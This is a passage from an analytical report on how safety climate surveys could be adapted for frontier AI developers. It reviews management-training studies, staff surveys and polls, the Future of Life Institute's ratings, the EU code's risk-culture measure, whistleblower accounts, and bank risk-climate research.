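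Senior managers took part in several trials, but the researchers did not vary their involvement separately. For example, *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* reports better climate and behaviour in a healthcare organisation after a programme that combined safety rounds by senior managers, training for supervisors and online discussions. Nobody can tell which of these made the difference. Tucker and Singer's trial is better evidence about executives because they randomly chose which hospitals would have the visits, and its average result was negative.

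Beckel and colleagues also looked for programmes that teach people to make decisions systematically, thoroughly and prudently, but found none. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to apply the research to AI developers, where a few decisions about training and release may matter more than thousands of daily conversations.

### Better scores without safer work

A company can teach its managers to talk about safety without changing what they do when safety becomes expensive. Climate questionnaires are vulnerable to this because employees learn much of what they know about their managers' priorities from what the managers tell them. Zohar and Polachek spent at most 90 minutes with each supervisor, which raised climate scores by about half a point relative to the control teams. The audits suggest that practice also improved, but a company that needed a better score for a licence could buy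 the same training without auditing its practice.

Training that has little to do with safety might also raise the scores. In a Canadian healthcare trial by Mullen and Kelloway (2009), which Beckel and colleagues summarise, some managers attended a half-day workshop on either safety leadership or general leadership, and others had no training. Employees gave higher climate scores to managers trained in safety leadership than to untrained ones, but those scores were not significantly higher than the ones for managers trained in general leadership. Perhaps good leaders also protect their staff better, or perhaps the scores again partly reflect how much staff like their manager.

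Managers' own reports are an especially poor test of whether training worked. After Schwatka's team gave construction supervisors a 2.5-hour course, the supervisors said they understood safety leadership better and intended to practise it more, but Beckel and colleagues note that the researchers found no measurable change among the workers. After a Swedish forestry company trained its managers, 79 per cent of them said the programme had improved safety, compared with 32 per cent of employees.

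Agreement between managers and workers also does not prove that their ratings are accurate. *Foremen's intervention to prevent falls and increase safety communication* (2016) reports that 84 foremen and their crews gave similar, improved ratings after an eight-hour course, and treats the similarity as a sign that the foremen's ratings were accurate. The evaluation used only surveys, so it cannot rule out that both groups learned from the course which answers sound good.

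The hospital trial is some evidence that staff don't rate safety climate higher just because managers show interest in safety. Executives visited the wards and asked about safety, but the nurses' ratings went down. If the nurses were reacting to problems that nobody fixed, they were judging managers by their actions, as a good climate survey requires.

At the dairy in Zohar and Luria's 2003 paper, supervisors began to talk about safety far more often, but they also talked more about quality, which they discussed more than safety throughout. Workers improved least at keeping doors shut, a rule that made them stop and start again every time they pushed a cart through. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety test that delays a launch. The dairy's results suggest that whether staff finish such a test is better evidence of a changed priority than how often their managers mention safety.

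## What surveys and ratings of AI developers have measured so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used a validated safety climate questionnaire, such as NOSACQ-50 or Zohar and Luria's scale, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or any other frontier AI developer. These companies may survey their staff privately, as many large employers do, but outsiders can't see the results.

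A non-profit is surveying AI company staff about speaking up, a marketing agency has polled "AI workers", and outside experts grade the companies' policies. Some employees have talked to journalists or resigned publicly. This evidence bears on how AI companies treat safety, but none of it measures what staff collectively think their managers prioritize.

### An anonymous survey of staff at six companies

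The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of employees who report problems at AI companies. It developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and the questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extended survey takes ten.

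AIWI asks what concerns employees might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them. Most of these questions are about psychological safety and reporting procedures rather than safety climate. An engineer may feel free to object to a launch and know where to send the objection, even if the company's executives always launch anyway. The questions about how companies evaluate concerns come closest to measuring management commitment.

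AIWI does not compare or rank companies. It tells employees that making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt the company, which removes one reason to slant their answers. Without a ranking, though, a regulator can't use the survey to find out which company has the worst problems. Ranking companies would be difficult anyway, because respondents don't have to name their employer. If they leave it out, researchers can't include them in a company average or check whether they agree with their colleagues.

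An anonymous online survey also has to keep outsiders from posing as employees. AIWI describes four checks:

- It recruits through particular entry points, so the route by which someone reached the survey is a first clue to where they work.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the questions.
- It asks about trivial details that only insiders should know.
- It removes contradictory answers once the data are in.

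These checks should catch most pranksters, but a former employee with a grudge could pass all of them, and a recent recruit might fail the trivia. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, yet it lists metadata on survey completion among its checks. The promise may cover only identifying data such as IP addresses, but an employee who fears being identified could notice the discrepancy and abandon the survey.

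Self-selection is a bigger problem than impostors. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees, of whom 200 have a serious safety concern. If 20 per cent of those 200 answered the survey but only 2 per cent of the other employees did, 40 of the 76 respondents would have a serious concern. That is more than half of the respondents, compared with a tenth of the staff.

Fear could bias the sample in the other direction. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about the company's whistleblowing system. AIWI's Karl Koch declined to name the company. Employees who knew about the letter might well avoid anything with AIWI's name on it, and the most worried employees might be the most likely to do so.

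AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results yet. Its descriptions of obstacles to raising concerns will probably be more useful than its percentages. If 30 people at one company independently describe the same obstacle, it is probably real, even though the share of their colleagues who have faced it is unknown.

### The Movchan Agency poll

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, whose results appeared in October 2026. In the poll, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity.

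It is unclear how many of these people, if any, work for a frontier AI developer. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or programmers who add chatbots to shopping websites. Frontier developers employ only a small share of the people who work on AI, so even a representative sample would mostly describe other companies.

The question was also broader than the headline. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who once kept quiet about an overoptimistic sales demonstration would count towards the 82 per cent. Because a single instance was enough, a person who had raised 20 concerns and withheld one would be counted the same as a person who never spoke up.

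Some of the other questions were about respondents' own opinions. For example, 72 per cent said they would support a pause in AI capability work. Someone at a careful company could also want a pause, so this is only weak evidence about employers.

The poll is some evidence that people in the wider industry keep concerns to themselves, but it would be a mistake to quote its 82 per cent figure as a finding about Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A marketing agency benefits from a striking number whether or not the sample is good, though that doesn't prove the number wrong.

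### Grades from outside experts

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

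Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The institute publishes only the average grades, so readers cannot check how closely the experts agreed.

Part of the evidence comes from a questionnaire that companies answer officially, rather than from a survey of their staff. The Future of Life Institute emailed nine companies 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing, and five companies replied. An item from the previous edition, in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), asks whether "your company" has a whistleblowing policy that covers staff working on frontier AI. A company may choose "prefer not to answer", which skips the rest of the section. In the hospital studies, senior managers' ratings were less closely associated with complications than those of front-line staff. A company's official reply, which it knows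 the institute will publish, is probably even less candid than a manager's private rating.

The table shows the governance grades, which cover company structure and whistleblowing, along with the institute's score for the quality of each whistleblowing policy.

| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy quality (0–10) | Replied to the 2026 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | Yes |
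| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 | No |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | Yes, but skipped whistleblowing |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | No |

The quality score combines 29 features of a good policy, such as whether an anonymous employee can exchange messages with the investigators. The institute gives zero wherever it has no information, so DeepSeek's 0.0 means that the institute found nothing to assess. That is a fair criticism of DeepSeek's transparency, but it doesn't show how the company treats an employee who objects. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, and its 5.6 is based largely on what Google told the institute.

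One of the 29 features is regular measurement of how well the system works, including cases of retaliation and the satisfaction of people who made reports. All nine companies scored zero on it. Such data would have reflected employees' experience.

Reading documents can uncover problems that employees don't know about. Meta's safety framework, for instance, requires the Chief AI Officer to approve a model before its release. The Chief AI Officer is also among those who receive employees' reports that the company has broken the framework. An employee could work at Meta for years without noticing this conflict of interest, and a climate survey would then miss it.

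### What the ratings call culture

The Future of Life Institute also has a "reporting culture" indicator, which covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and expect somebody to act. This is much closer to what a survey could measure. The evidence may include past whistleblowing cases, non-disparagement agreements, leaders' public statements, leaks, departures and outside evidence of psychological safety. The institute's description of best practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

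No company's entry under this indicator mentions such a survey. The experts instead had summaries of news reports and court cases, which are hard to compare across companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation. Their staff may be content or too frightened to talk, or journalists may cover these companies less. The Saudi hospital units with no recorded falls were similarly hard to interpret.

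Some of the entries have little to do with AI safety. Google DeepMind's entry includes the case of a Google sales employee who claimed that the company retaliated after she reported a manager's behaviour with clients. Google denied it, and a judge dismissed her claims. The case may be relevant to whether people at Google can report misconduct, but it is almost no help in judging whether anyone would delay a model. Including such loosely related material in a questionnaire would count as contamination.

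If a company did run the survey, the 70 per cent threshold would also need careful interpretation. At a company with 2,000 employees, 600 could be afraid to speak and the company would still pass. Those 600 could include everyone who tests models for dangerous capabilities. Sexton and colleagues found similar unevenness between clinical areas in hospitals.

Other ratings cover safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates these frameworks, and its December 2025 rating had separate scores for "risk culture" and "speak-up culture". These scores are based on what a company has written about culture, so a company can earn credit for promising an anonymous reporting channel even if no employee has used it.

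The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its own assessment of frameworks, so its evidence shows what an assessor can list under "culture" without surveying staff. In the winter 2025 edition, the institute listed Anthropic's anonymous reporting channels and OpenAI employees' access to summaries of safety test results. For Z.ai, it listed the names of three safety teams and their headcount of 20 to 30 technical staff, which describes resources rather than safety climate.

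A rating based on documents can also change quickly. The winter edition found no mention of internal reporting or protection from retaliation in Meta's framework. In April 2026 Meta published a new framework that described both, and the summer edition's entry on culture includes them. Yet the Future of Life Institute also advised Meta to "align culture with policy", because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir. Neither edition could have detected any change in how Meta's employees viewed the company.

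The organisations that produce these ratings are fairly open about this limit. The institute concedes that its method may undervalue "hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". AIWI, which has its own rating of whistleblowing policies, says in its *Call on AI Companies* that it evaluates only transparency, not culture or past retaliation. When AIWI launched that campaign, five of the six companies it targeted had not published their policies. By mid-2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had public ones. This is progress on transparency, but it does not show what employees believe.

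### The European code's staff survey

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a reason to ask their staff directly about safety culture. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. That makes it one of the few rulebooks aimed specifically at frontier developers.

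Measure 8.3 of that chapter commits companies to "promote a healthy risk culture", which means encouraging the people who manage systemic risks to take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The measure lists seven example indicators of such a culture. The fourth is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework.

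The Future of Life Institute summarises Measure 8.3 of the code in both its winter and summer editions, but its list of examples leaves out the survey that the code mentions.

The survey is optional because the seven indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a company can follow the measure without asking its staff anything. The measure also lets the company choose the questionnaire, the response rate and the passing score, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. A company could ask one easy question, get answers from a third of its staff and report that they were comfortable.

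Even a well-run survey on these three topics would miss the central part of safety climate, because none of them covers whether managers delay a release when the tests are unfinished. Comfort with raising concerns is psychological safety. Awareness of the channels and understanding of the framework are knowledge, and employees can know a framework well while seeing executives ignore it.

Two other indicators in the measure have weaknesses also found in other industries. The first is whether leaders communicate the safety framework clearly to staff, but what leaders say is a poor test of their priorities. The second is whether staff actively use internal reporting channels, but a large number of reports can be a good or a bad sign, as in hospitals. The measure sensibly also includes whether the company acts on the reports.

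Unlike many questionnaires, the code rightly deals with resources, including staff, money and computing power, in a separate measure from risk culture.

In the 2026 index, none of the nine companies' entries on culture mentions the kind of survey that Measure 8.3 describes. The closest wording is in xAI's risk management framework, where the company said it intended to survey employees about important future developments in AI and publish the results. That survey would show what xAI's staff expect from the technology, not whether they think their managers put safety first.

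Companies can also copy language about culture from a template. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and included a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. An outsider who read similar text in a real company's framework would still not know whether the company had surveyed anyone or what the answers were.

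### Resignations and other testimony

Insiders have provided the most direct accounts of how AI companies treat safety. In March 2024, TIME reported that the consultancy Gladstone AI had spoken with more than 200 people for a report commissioned by the US State Department. They included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and some safety staff were worried about the incentives behind their executives' decisions. These accounts are now dated because the companies have since changed their models, policies and many of their staff.

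Three months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

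Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). Other AI employees have also resigned publicly over safety, according to *'Gambling with our lives'*, a report on the Utah news site KSL.

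According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), some current employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release. In November, more than two dozen sources described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it, Mills reports.

Robinson's criticism deserves attention because Robinson led the writing of safety reports and was well placed to see how the company handled inconvenient results. But "broken" is one person's judgment of a whole culture. OpenAI's reply about controls doesn't address that judgment, because controls can improve while staff still believe that deadlines come first. The company could have answered more directly by publishing the results of an independent staff survey.

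Coxon's warning combines the claim that AI is extremely dangerous, which is a judgement about the technology, with the claim that the companies are behaving irresponsibly, which concerns their priorities. A survey would have to separate the two. Beus and colleagues made the same distinction when they removed "My job is hazardous" from their pool of questions. Two researchers could disagree completely about extinction risk and still agree on whether their manager would delay a launch.

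Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands of employees between them. The article doesn't establish whether the sources are unusually worried and the other employees fairly content, or whether many of their colleagues share their concerns but are less willing to speak.

Collections of cases have the same limitation. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and big technology companies and has published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It relied on public information and did not contact the companies. All six named cases had some effect on the company, but cases with no effect are less likely to become well known. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. These companies may handle safety worse than their rivals, or journalists may watch them more closely.

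Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend financial rewards, legal protection and anonymous reporting. Their cases help explain why people speak out, but don't include people who saw something similar and kept quiet. A staff survey can reach some of those people.

Testimony is better than a survey at supplying details. According to AIWI's summary of the anonymous cases, OpenAI cut safety evaluations for flagship models from months to days, and xAI had only two or three people in its safety organisation for most of 2025. A regulator could check both claims against company records, whereas a climate score of 2.7 doesn't identify anything specific to check.

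Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case. In response to later dismissals, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers for a living, so he is not neutral, but he probably hears more of these accounts than most people do.

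A staff survey could show why the executive's colleagues think OpenAI dismissed her, but not the actual reason. Their beliefs matter whichever account is correct, because if most of the safety staff think she lost her job for objecting, they will be slower to object.

Departures can also distort later surveys. Suppose seven members of a ten-person safety team rate management's commitment at 4 out of 5 and the other three rate it at 2, for an average of 3.4. If the three critics resign, the average rises to 4.0 although no manager has changed anything. That gain is larger than the one Zohar and Polachek achieved by giving supervisors feedback. The resignations could also lower the average if the remaining seven take them as a warning and reduce their ratings. A rising score at an AI company is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who has left since the last survey and how they answered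 it.

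## Rewriting the questions for AI developers

A frontier AI developer would learn little from giving its staff an existing questionnaire unchanged. An engineer could truthfully agree with the Nordic questionnaire's statement that "we who work here help each other to work safely", because nobody in the office gets hurt. The questions need to describe the dangers that AI developers create and the decisions that control those dangers.

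### How AI development differs

As in a hospital, most of the people an AI developer could harm do not work there, and its engineers may never meet them. Questions about what happens "here" would therefore miss most of the harm.

Construction workers have seen accidents, so they know how their managers respond to one. Staff at AI developers can report what happened after a worrying test result, but not how their executives behave after a catastrophe caused by people losing control of an AI model, because nobody has lived through one.

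Staff at AI developers disagree about what the danger is, whereas construction workers agree that falling off a scaffold is dangerous. One AI researcher may fear human extinction, while a colleague regards that as science fiction and worries about bad medical advice.

Finally, a handful of executives at an AI developer decide when to train, release or stop a model, often in meetings that few employees attend, whereas work crews see their foremen decide every day whether to stop unsafe work. Many of the developer's staff would be guessing about the executives' decisions or repeating what they had heard. If they had all read the same internal announcement, their survey answers might agree closely even if none of them had seen how the executives decide.

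### Manheim's argument

In *Safety culture for AI is important*, a forum post that introduces a longer paper, David Manheim argues that AI lacks most of the conditions under which other industries built a safety culture. People usually have to agree on the risks first. They also pay more attention to dangers they face every day or have suffered from, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on someone else. Other industries reinforced good habits with checklists and drills, which suit familiar dangers better than new ones.

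AI companies also took their habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Manheim adds that AI companies, unlike airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, do not put safety above profit.

If Manheim is right, a good safety culture will be hard to build at an AI developer, but a survey could still detect a bad one. Staff at a careless company can agree that it is careless, and they can notice that a launch went ahead before the tests were complete even if they disagree about the risks.

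The contrast with other industries also makes them look better than they are. At Texas City, managers restarted a refinery unit although they knew some of its instruments were faulty. Researchers developed climate surveys for workplaces where safety competes with production, so such a survey should be able to identify a company that favours production.

Manheim's point about exposure is a bigger problem for a survey. Workers learn their managers' priorities from repeated conflicts between safety and speed, and staff at a company that releases a few major models a year see few such conflicts. Manheim suggests that red-teaming (deliberately attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), audits and risk analysis could provide the missing routines. They would also give staff more decisions to observe, since someone has to decide what to do about each finding.

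A reader who commented on the post went further and argued that industries adopt a safety mindset only after a loss, usually of human life. The paper's main example, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, led to major reforms although the reader could find no deaths attributed to it, so a frightening accident may be enough even without deaths. The reader also pointed out that Chernobyl and Fukushima came later and were worse. Both happened in other countries, so they are weak evidence against the American reforms.

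### General or industry-specific questions

The case for writing new questions depends partly on whether tailored questionnaires predict safety outcomes better than general ones. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) compared the two by pooling 120 samples with 81,213 people. Of these samples, 84 used general questionnaires, such as NOSACQ-50, and 36 used industry-specific ones. The table gives the average correlations after correction for measurement error, with the number of samples in brackets.

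| Outcome | General questionnaires | Industry-specific questionnaires | Significant difference after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety behaviour | 0.47 (62) | 0.53 (24) | Yes |
| Perceived risk of the job | −0.38 (16) | −0.51 (4) | Yes |
| Accidents and injuries | −0.17 (36) | −0.10 (11) | No |
| Other adverse events, such as errors and near misses | −0.32 (13) | −0.09 (9) | Yes |

The adjustment accounted for each industry's injury rate and, for accidents and other adverse events, whether they happened before or after the survey.

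Industry-specific questionnaires predicted safety behaviour and perceived risk better, and general ones predicted other adverse events better. Jiang and colleagues had expected a similar pattern, reasoning that a broken bone is the same in every industry, so a general questionnaire should predict it well, whereas safe behaviour means different things in a dental surgery and a paper mill. Their results fit this theory only partly, because the difference was not significant for accidents and injuries, the outcomes to which the theory applies most clearly.

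Reporting habits might explain the gap for other adverse events, since a good climate can make staff more willing to report them. Hospitals supplied 21 of the 120 samples and often use questionnaires written for healthcare. If many of the industry-specific results came from hospitals, fuller reporting could have moved their average towards zero.

The advantages of industry-specific questionnaires are also modest. The difference for safety behaviour is small, and a question about handwashing may predict answers about handwashing just because the two are alike. The result for perceived risk comes from four samples with 1,099 people. A strong link with perceived risk may not be an advantage anyway, because a climate score should differ from a measure of how dangerous the job is. He et al. found the opposite, with hazard more closely related to general questionnaires, so neither result is a good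 reason to choose one kind over the other.

Jiang and colleagues counted a questionnaire as industry-specific if it gave any context, even if it only added "in your health care setting" to a general statement about managers. Their averages are therefore weak evidence about thoroughly tailored questionnaires. The averages also cover only individuals' perceptions, because too few studies had measured climate for whole groups.

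The sensible choice for AI developers is to use both general and specific statements and score them separately. A short general part, identical at every company, would allow comparisons and might predict incidents better. Specific statements would give a company a clearer idea of what to fix. NFA allows users to take individual dimensions or items from NOSACQ-50, so a company could use some of them for the general part, though the validation of the full questionnaire would not automatically apply to the selection.

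### Risk climate in banks

Banks offer the closest precedent, because their staff do office work and much of the harm from their mistakes falls on customers and taxpayers. Elizabeth Sheedy, Barbara Griffin and Jennifer Barbour adapted the idea of safety climate to banks. Their scale measures "risk climate", which means employees' shared perceptions of the priority that risk management gets. It has 18 statements in four groups:

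- Avoidance (six statements) covers whether people ignore or excuse problems, for example "senior leaders don't want to hear about bad news".
- Valued (four statements) covers whether the organisation respects risk management and the people who do it.
- Proactive (five statements) covers whether staff look for problems early and learn from them.
- Manager (three statements) covers whether the immediate manager sets a good example.

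Sheedy and Griffin (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, asked staff at three large banks, two Australian and one North American, 22 questions about risk culture. They collected 10,730 responses from 113 business units. Response rates ranged from 21 to 41 per cent, so the staff who answered may not have been typical.

Colleagues mostly agreed with each other. Of the 452 unit scores, 95 per cent reached the usual agreement threshold of 0.70. Although that threshold is lenient, the result counts against the worry that office workers have no shared view of how their employer treats a danger to outsiders.

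Units within the same bank differed a great deal. The share of favourable scores for avoidance ranged from 28 per cent in one unit to 90 per cent in another. The published averages imply that which bank people worked for explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in individual answers on avoidance. Sheedy and Griffin could still rank the banks reliably because they had thousands of respondents. A ranking of AI companies might look equally reliable but be a poor guide to any particular team.

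The bank study also offers evidence on whether climate helps explain behaviour once formal arrangements are accounted for. The survey asked staff to rate their bank's risk training, pay system, policies and risk managers. These ratings and personal characteristics explained 28 per cent of the variation in how often people admitted to bad behaviour, such as bending the rules. Risk climate explained another 13 per cent. For good behaviour, such as speaking up, it added 6 per cent. The same people supplied every answer, so their mood could account for some of this. But if the climate questions had only measured staff's opinion of the formal arrangements again, they would have added almost nothing.

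A bank can manage risk carefully and still treat its customers badly. In *The Role of Risk Climate and Ethical Self-interest Climate*, Sheedy, Garcia and Jepsen (2020) asked 677 employees of three Australian pension funds whether they would exaggerate or misrepresent the truth to help their employer. Avoidance was the only part of risk climate that predicted this willingness at all three funds, with standardised coefficients between 0.18 and 0.28. The "valued" statements did not predict it at any fund.

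Three statements about selfishness, such as "People around here are mostly out for themselves", predicted willingness to mislead better than risk climate did. Once the researchers accounted for these answers, risk climate generally explained nothing more, except for avoidance at one fund. But where colleagues seemed unselfish, good scores for avoidance, proactive behaviour and managers went with less willingness to mislead, though not at every fund.

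Sheedy and colleagues explain that risk climate, as financial companies practise it, has no ethical dimension. It concerns harm to the company, and customers matter only if mistreating them leads to fines or bad publicity. An AI developer could likewise guard against lawsuits while neglecting dangers for which nobody would sue. Each survey statement should therefore specify who would be harmed. *Balancing profit and customer care* (Down, 2023) explores the related question of what risk climate should mean in Australian banks.

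Sheedy and colleagues suspect that the "valued" statements failed because employees struggle to tell what their organisation really values from what it claims to value. Where colleagues seemed selfish, higher "valued" scores were even associated with more willingness to mislead. An AI company whose founders talk constantly about safety would probably score highly on such statements whatever its executives did. Questions about what happens to bad news look more promising, although the pension study measured only what people said they would do, and just 14 per cent of staff at one fund answered.

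### Computer security and research laboratories

A questionnaire can run smoothly and still fail to detect the problem that prompted it. In *When Technology Isn't Enough*, Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot survey of cybersecurity culture at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, energy systems and other equipment. They chose two countries because staff in one had done better than staff in the other in phishing tests, in which the company sends its employees fake scam emails. The survey had 62 statements, mostly from two validated questionnaires.

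The survey found little difference between the two countries. Average scores were high in both, between 3.86 and 4.68 out of 5, and only one of nine comparisons was significant. In that comparison, the country with the worse phishing record scored better. The second country had only 34 respondents, so moderate differences could have gone undetected.

The choice of questions probably mattered as well. Most were about respondents' own knowledge, attitudes and habits, such as how they handled passwords. Only one was about the priority their part of the business gave security, and even that was about raising awareness. A similar survey at an AI developer would test whether engineers know the safety policy but not whether executives follow it.

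Nearly all of the 30 employees interviewed said they would be comfortable reporting a security concern, but most had only ever reported phishing emails and were unsure what else was worth reporting. Asking only about comfort would have produced a misleadingly reassuring answer. The European code suggests an anonymous survey that asks AI developers' staff how comfortable they are raising concerns, which could mislead in the same way unless it also asked what they had reported.

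Some employees in Bach and colleagues' survey mistook the email invitation for phishing and reported it, especially in the country where staff had learned not to click on links. The response rate there was 30 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the other country. AI developers also train their staff to distrust unexpected links, so surveyors would need to announce the survey through a channel that employees trust.

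University laboratories combine research with physical danger. *Safety climate in university laboratories. Part I* (2023) used answers from 993 people at different universities to build a model with three factors, then weighted the factors and combined them into one number for risk assessments. This suggests that climate questions can be adapted to work among researchers. The study does not establish that the scores predict accidents, and a single number does not show which factor is weak.

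*Development and validation of biosafety climate scale* (Mareedu, 2021) covers a danger more like those from AI, because an infectious agent that escapes from a laboratory can harm the public. Mareedu built the scale using exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis, and surveyed researchers and biosafety professionals at US public universities. A survey of AI developers should likewise compare people who build models with people who test whether the models are dangerous.

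Answers to direct questions about whether a workplace is safe can be hard to interpret. *From Survey to Action* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of 245 laboratory workers at an American university called their laboratory safe, although 52 per cent classed it as moderate or high risk. The paper suggests that they had come to see the risk as normal. They may instead have meant that the work was dangerous but the precautions were good. The survey was not a validated climate scale, and its question could not distinguish between these explanations. An AI developer that asked its staff "Is our work safe?" would have the same difficulty.

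Climate questionnaires can also cover conduct that poses no physical danger. *Assessing the climate for research ethics in labs* presents a short scale measuring whether laboratory members think their group is committed to ethical research. It reports preliminary evidence from 570 postdoctoral researchers, who do much the same kind of work as many employees of AI developers.

### The seven Nordic dimensions

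NOSACQ-50 is a reasonable starting point because its statements describe the group and its managers. Some statements need a new referent, the person, group or event they refer to.

**Management priority, commitment and competence** carries over best. Management commitment was also the most dependable predictor of injuries in the pooled studies. The statement that management encourages people to follow safety rules "even when the work schedule is tight" would suit a software company almost unchanged. "Management" should become "the executives who approve releases" or "my direct manager", because the two may have different priorities. The statement that management lacks the ability to deal with safety requires more care. Nobody yet knows how to control a model far more capable than its developers, so a low score might reflect the state of the science rather than the quality of the executives.

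The **management empowerment** questions cover whether management involves employees in safety decisions. That makes sense on a building site, because the employees are at risk and know the site. At an AI developer, most of the people at risk are not employees, and the company may have good reasons to restrict details about biological weapons to a few specialists. A better question is whether the people who test a model have a say in its release.

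**Management justice** carries over with one addition. The item "Management looks for causes, not guilty persons, when an accident occurs" works if "accident" becomes "incident" and the form gives an example, such as a model released with a serious fault. But the worst accidents have not happened, so the more important test of fairness is what happens to someone who objects to a launch, and the questionnaire should include an item about this.

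**Workers' safety commitment** fails as written, because "work safely" suggests avoiding injury to oneself. "Protect the public" would help, but people who joined a company to make AI safe would probably all say they do that. Asking about particular groups would be more informative. A commenter in *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an online discussion of how AI companies could organise for safety, argues that a reliable company needs its leaders and its best capabilities researchers (who make models more powerful) to take existential safety seriously. Safety staff could be asked whether those colleagues act on their warnings.

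**Workers' safety priority and refusal of risk** applies only partly to AI developers. Staff can say whether people break safety rules to finish on time, if the company has written rules. Their answers also depend on how sensible the rules are, because people who prioritize safety may still break excessive ones. The same commenter describes biosafety rules as too strict and gives the example of a full 15 minutes of handwashing after a spill on the hands.

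A survey for AI developers should drop the statement that workers consider minor accidents a normal part of daily work. Agreement is a bad sign on a building site, but software teams expect small failures, and red-teamers are paid to cause them. Agreement within a red team might only mean that people are doing their job.

The communication questions in **Communication, learning and trust in co-workers' competence** should be rewritten to ask whether a concern reached someone with the power to act and whether that person answered it. Engineers may talk freely about safety among themselves without any of it reaching the executives who decide on a release. Trust in co-workers' competence is a poor measure here, because even very competent people lack proven methods for some of these dangers.

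**Trust in the efficacy of safety systems** doesn't work as a measure for severe dangers. A worker is right to trust a sound guard rail, but tests and monitoring of AI models are imperfect, and the people who know them best may trust them least. A high score could mean that the systems work well or that staff are complacent, so nobody could tell whether it was good. A company could instead ask staff whether anything changes when a test finds a serious problem.

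### Three meanings of "safety"

Even a well-chosen statement will mislead if staff understand "safety" differently. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports that a review of AI safety research published up to November 2023 found papers on a wide range of risks. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while the others concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity. Staff at frontier developers may have different interests from these researchers, but they have no more reason to share a single definition.

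A questionnaire should therefore avoid the bare word and ask about three dangers separately, each with a short definition at the top of the page:

- Harm to users means that someone who uses a product in the ordinary way suffers from it, for example by following dangerous medical advice.
- Severe misuse means that someone deliberately uses a model to cause great harm, for example to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.
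- Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

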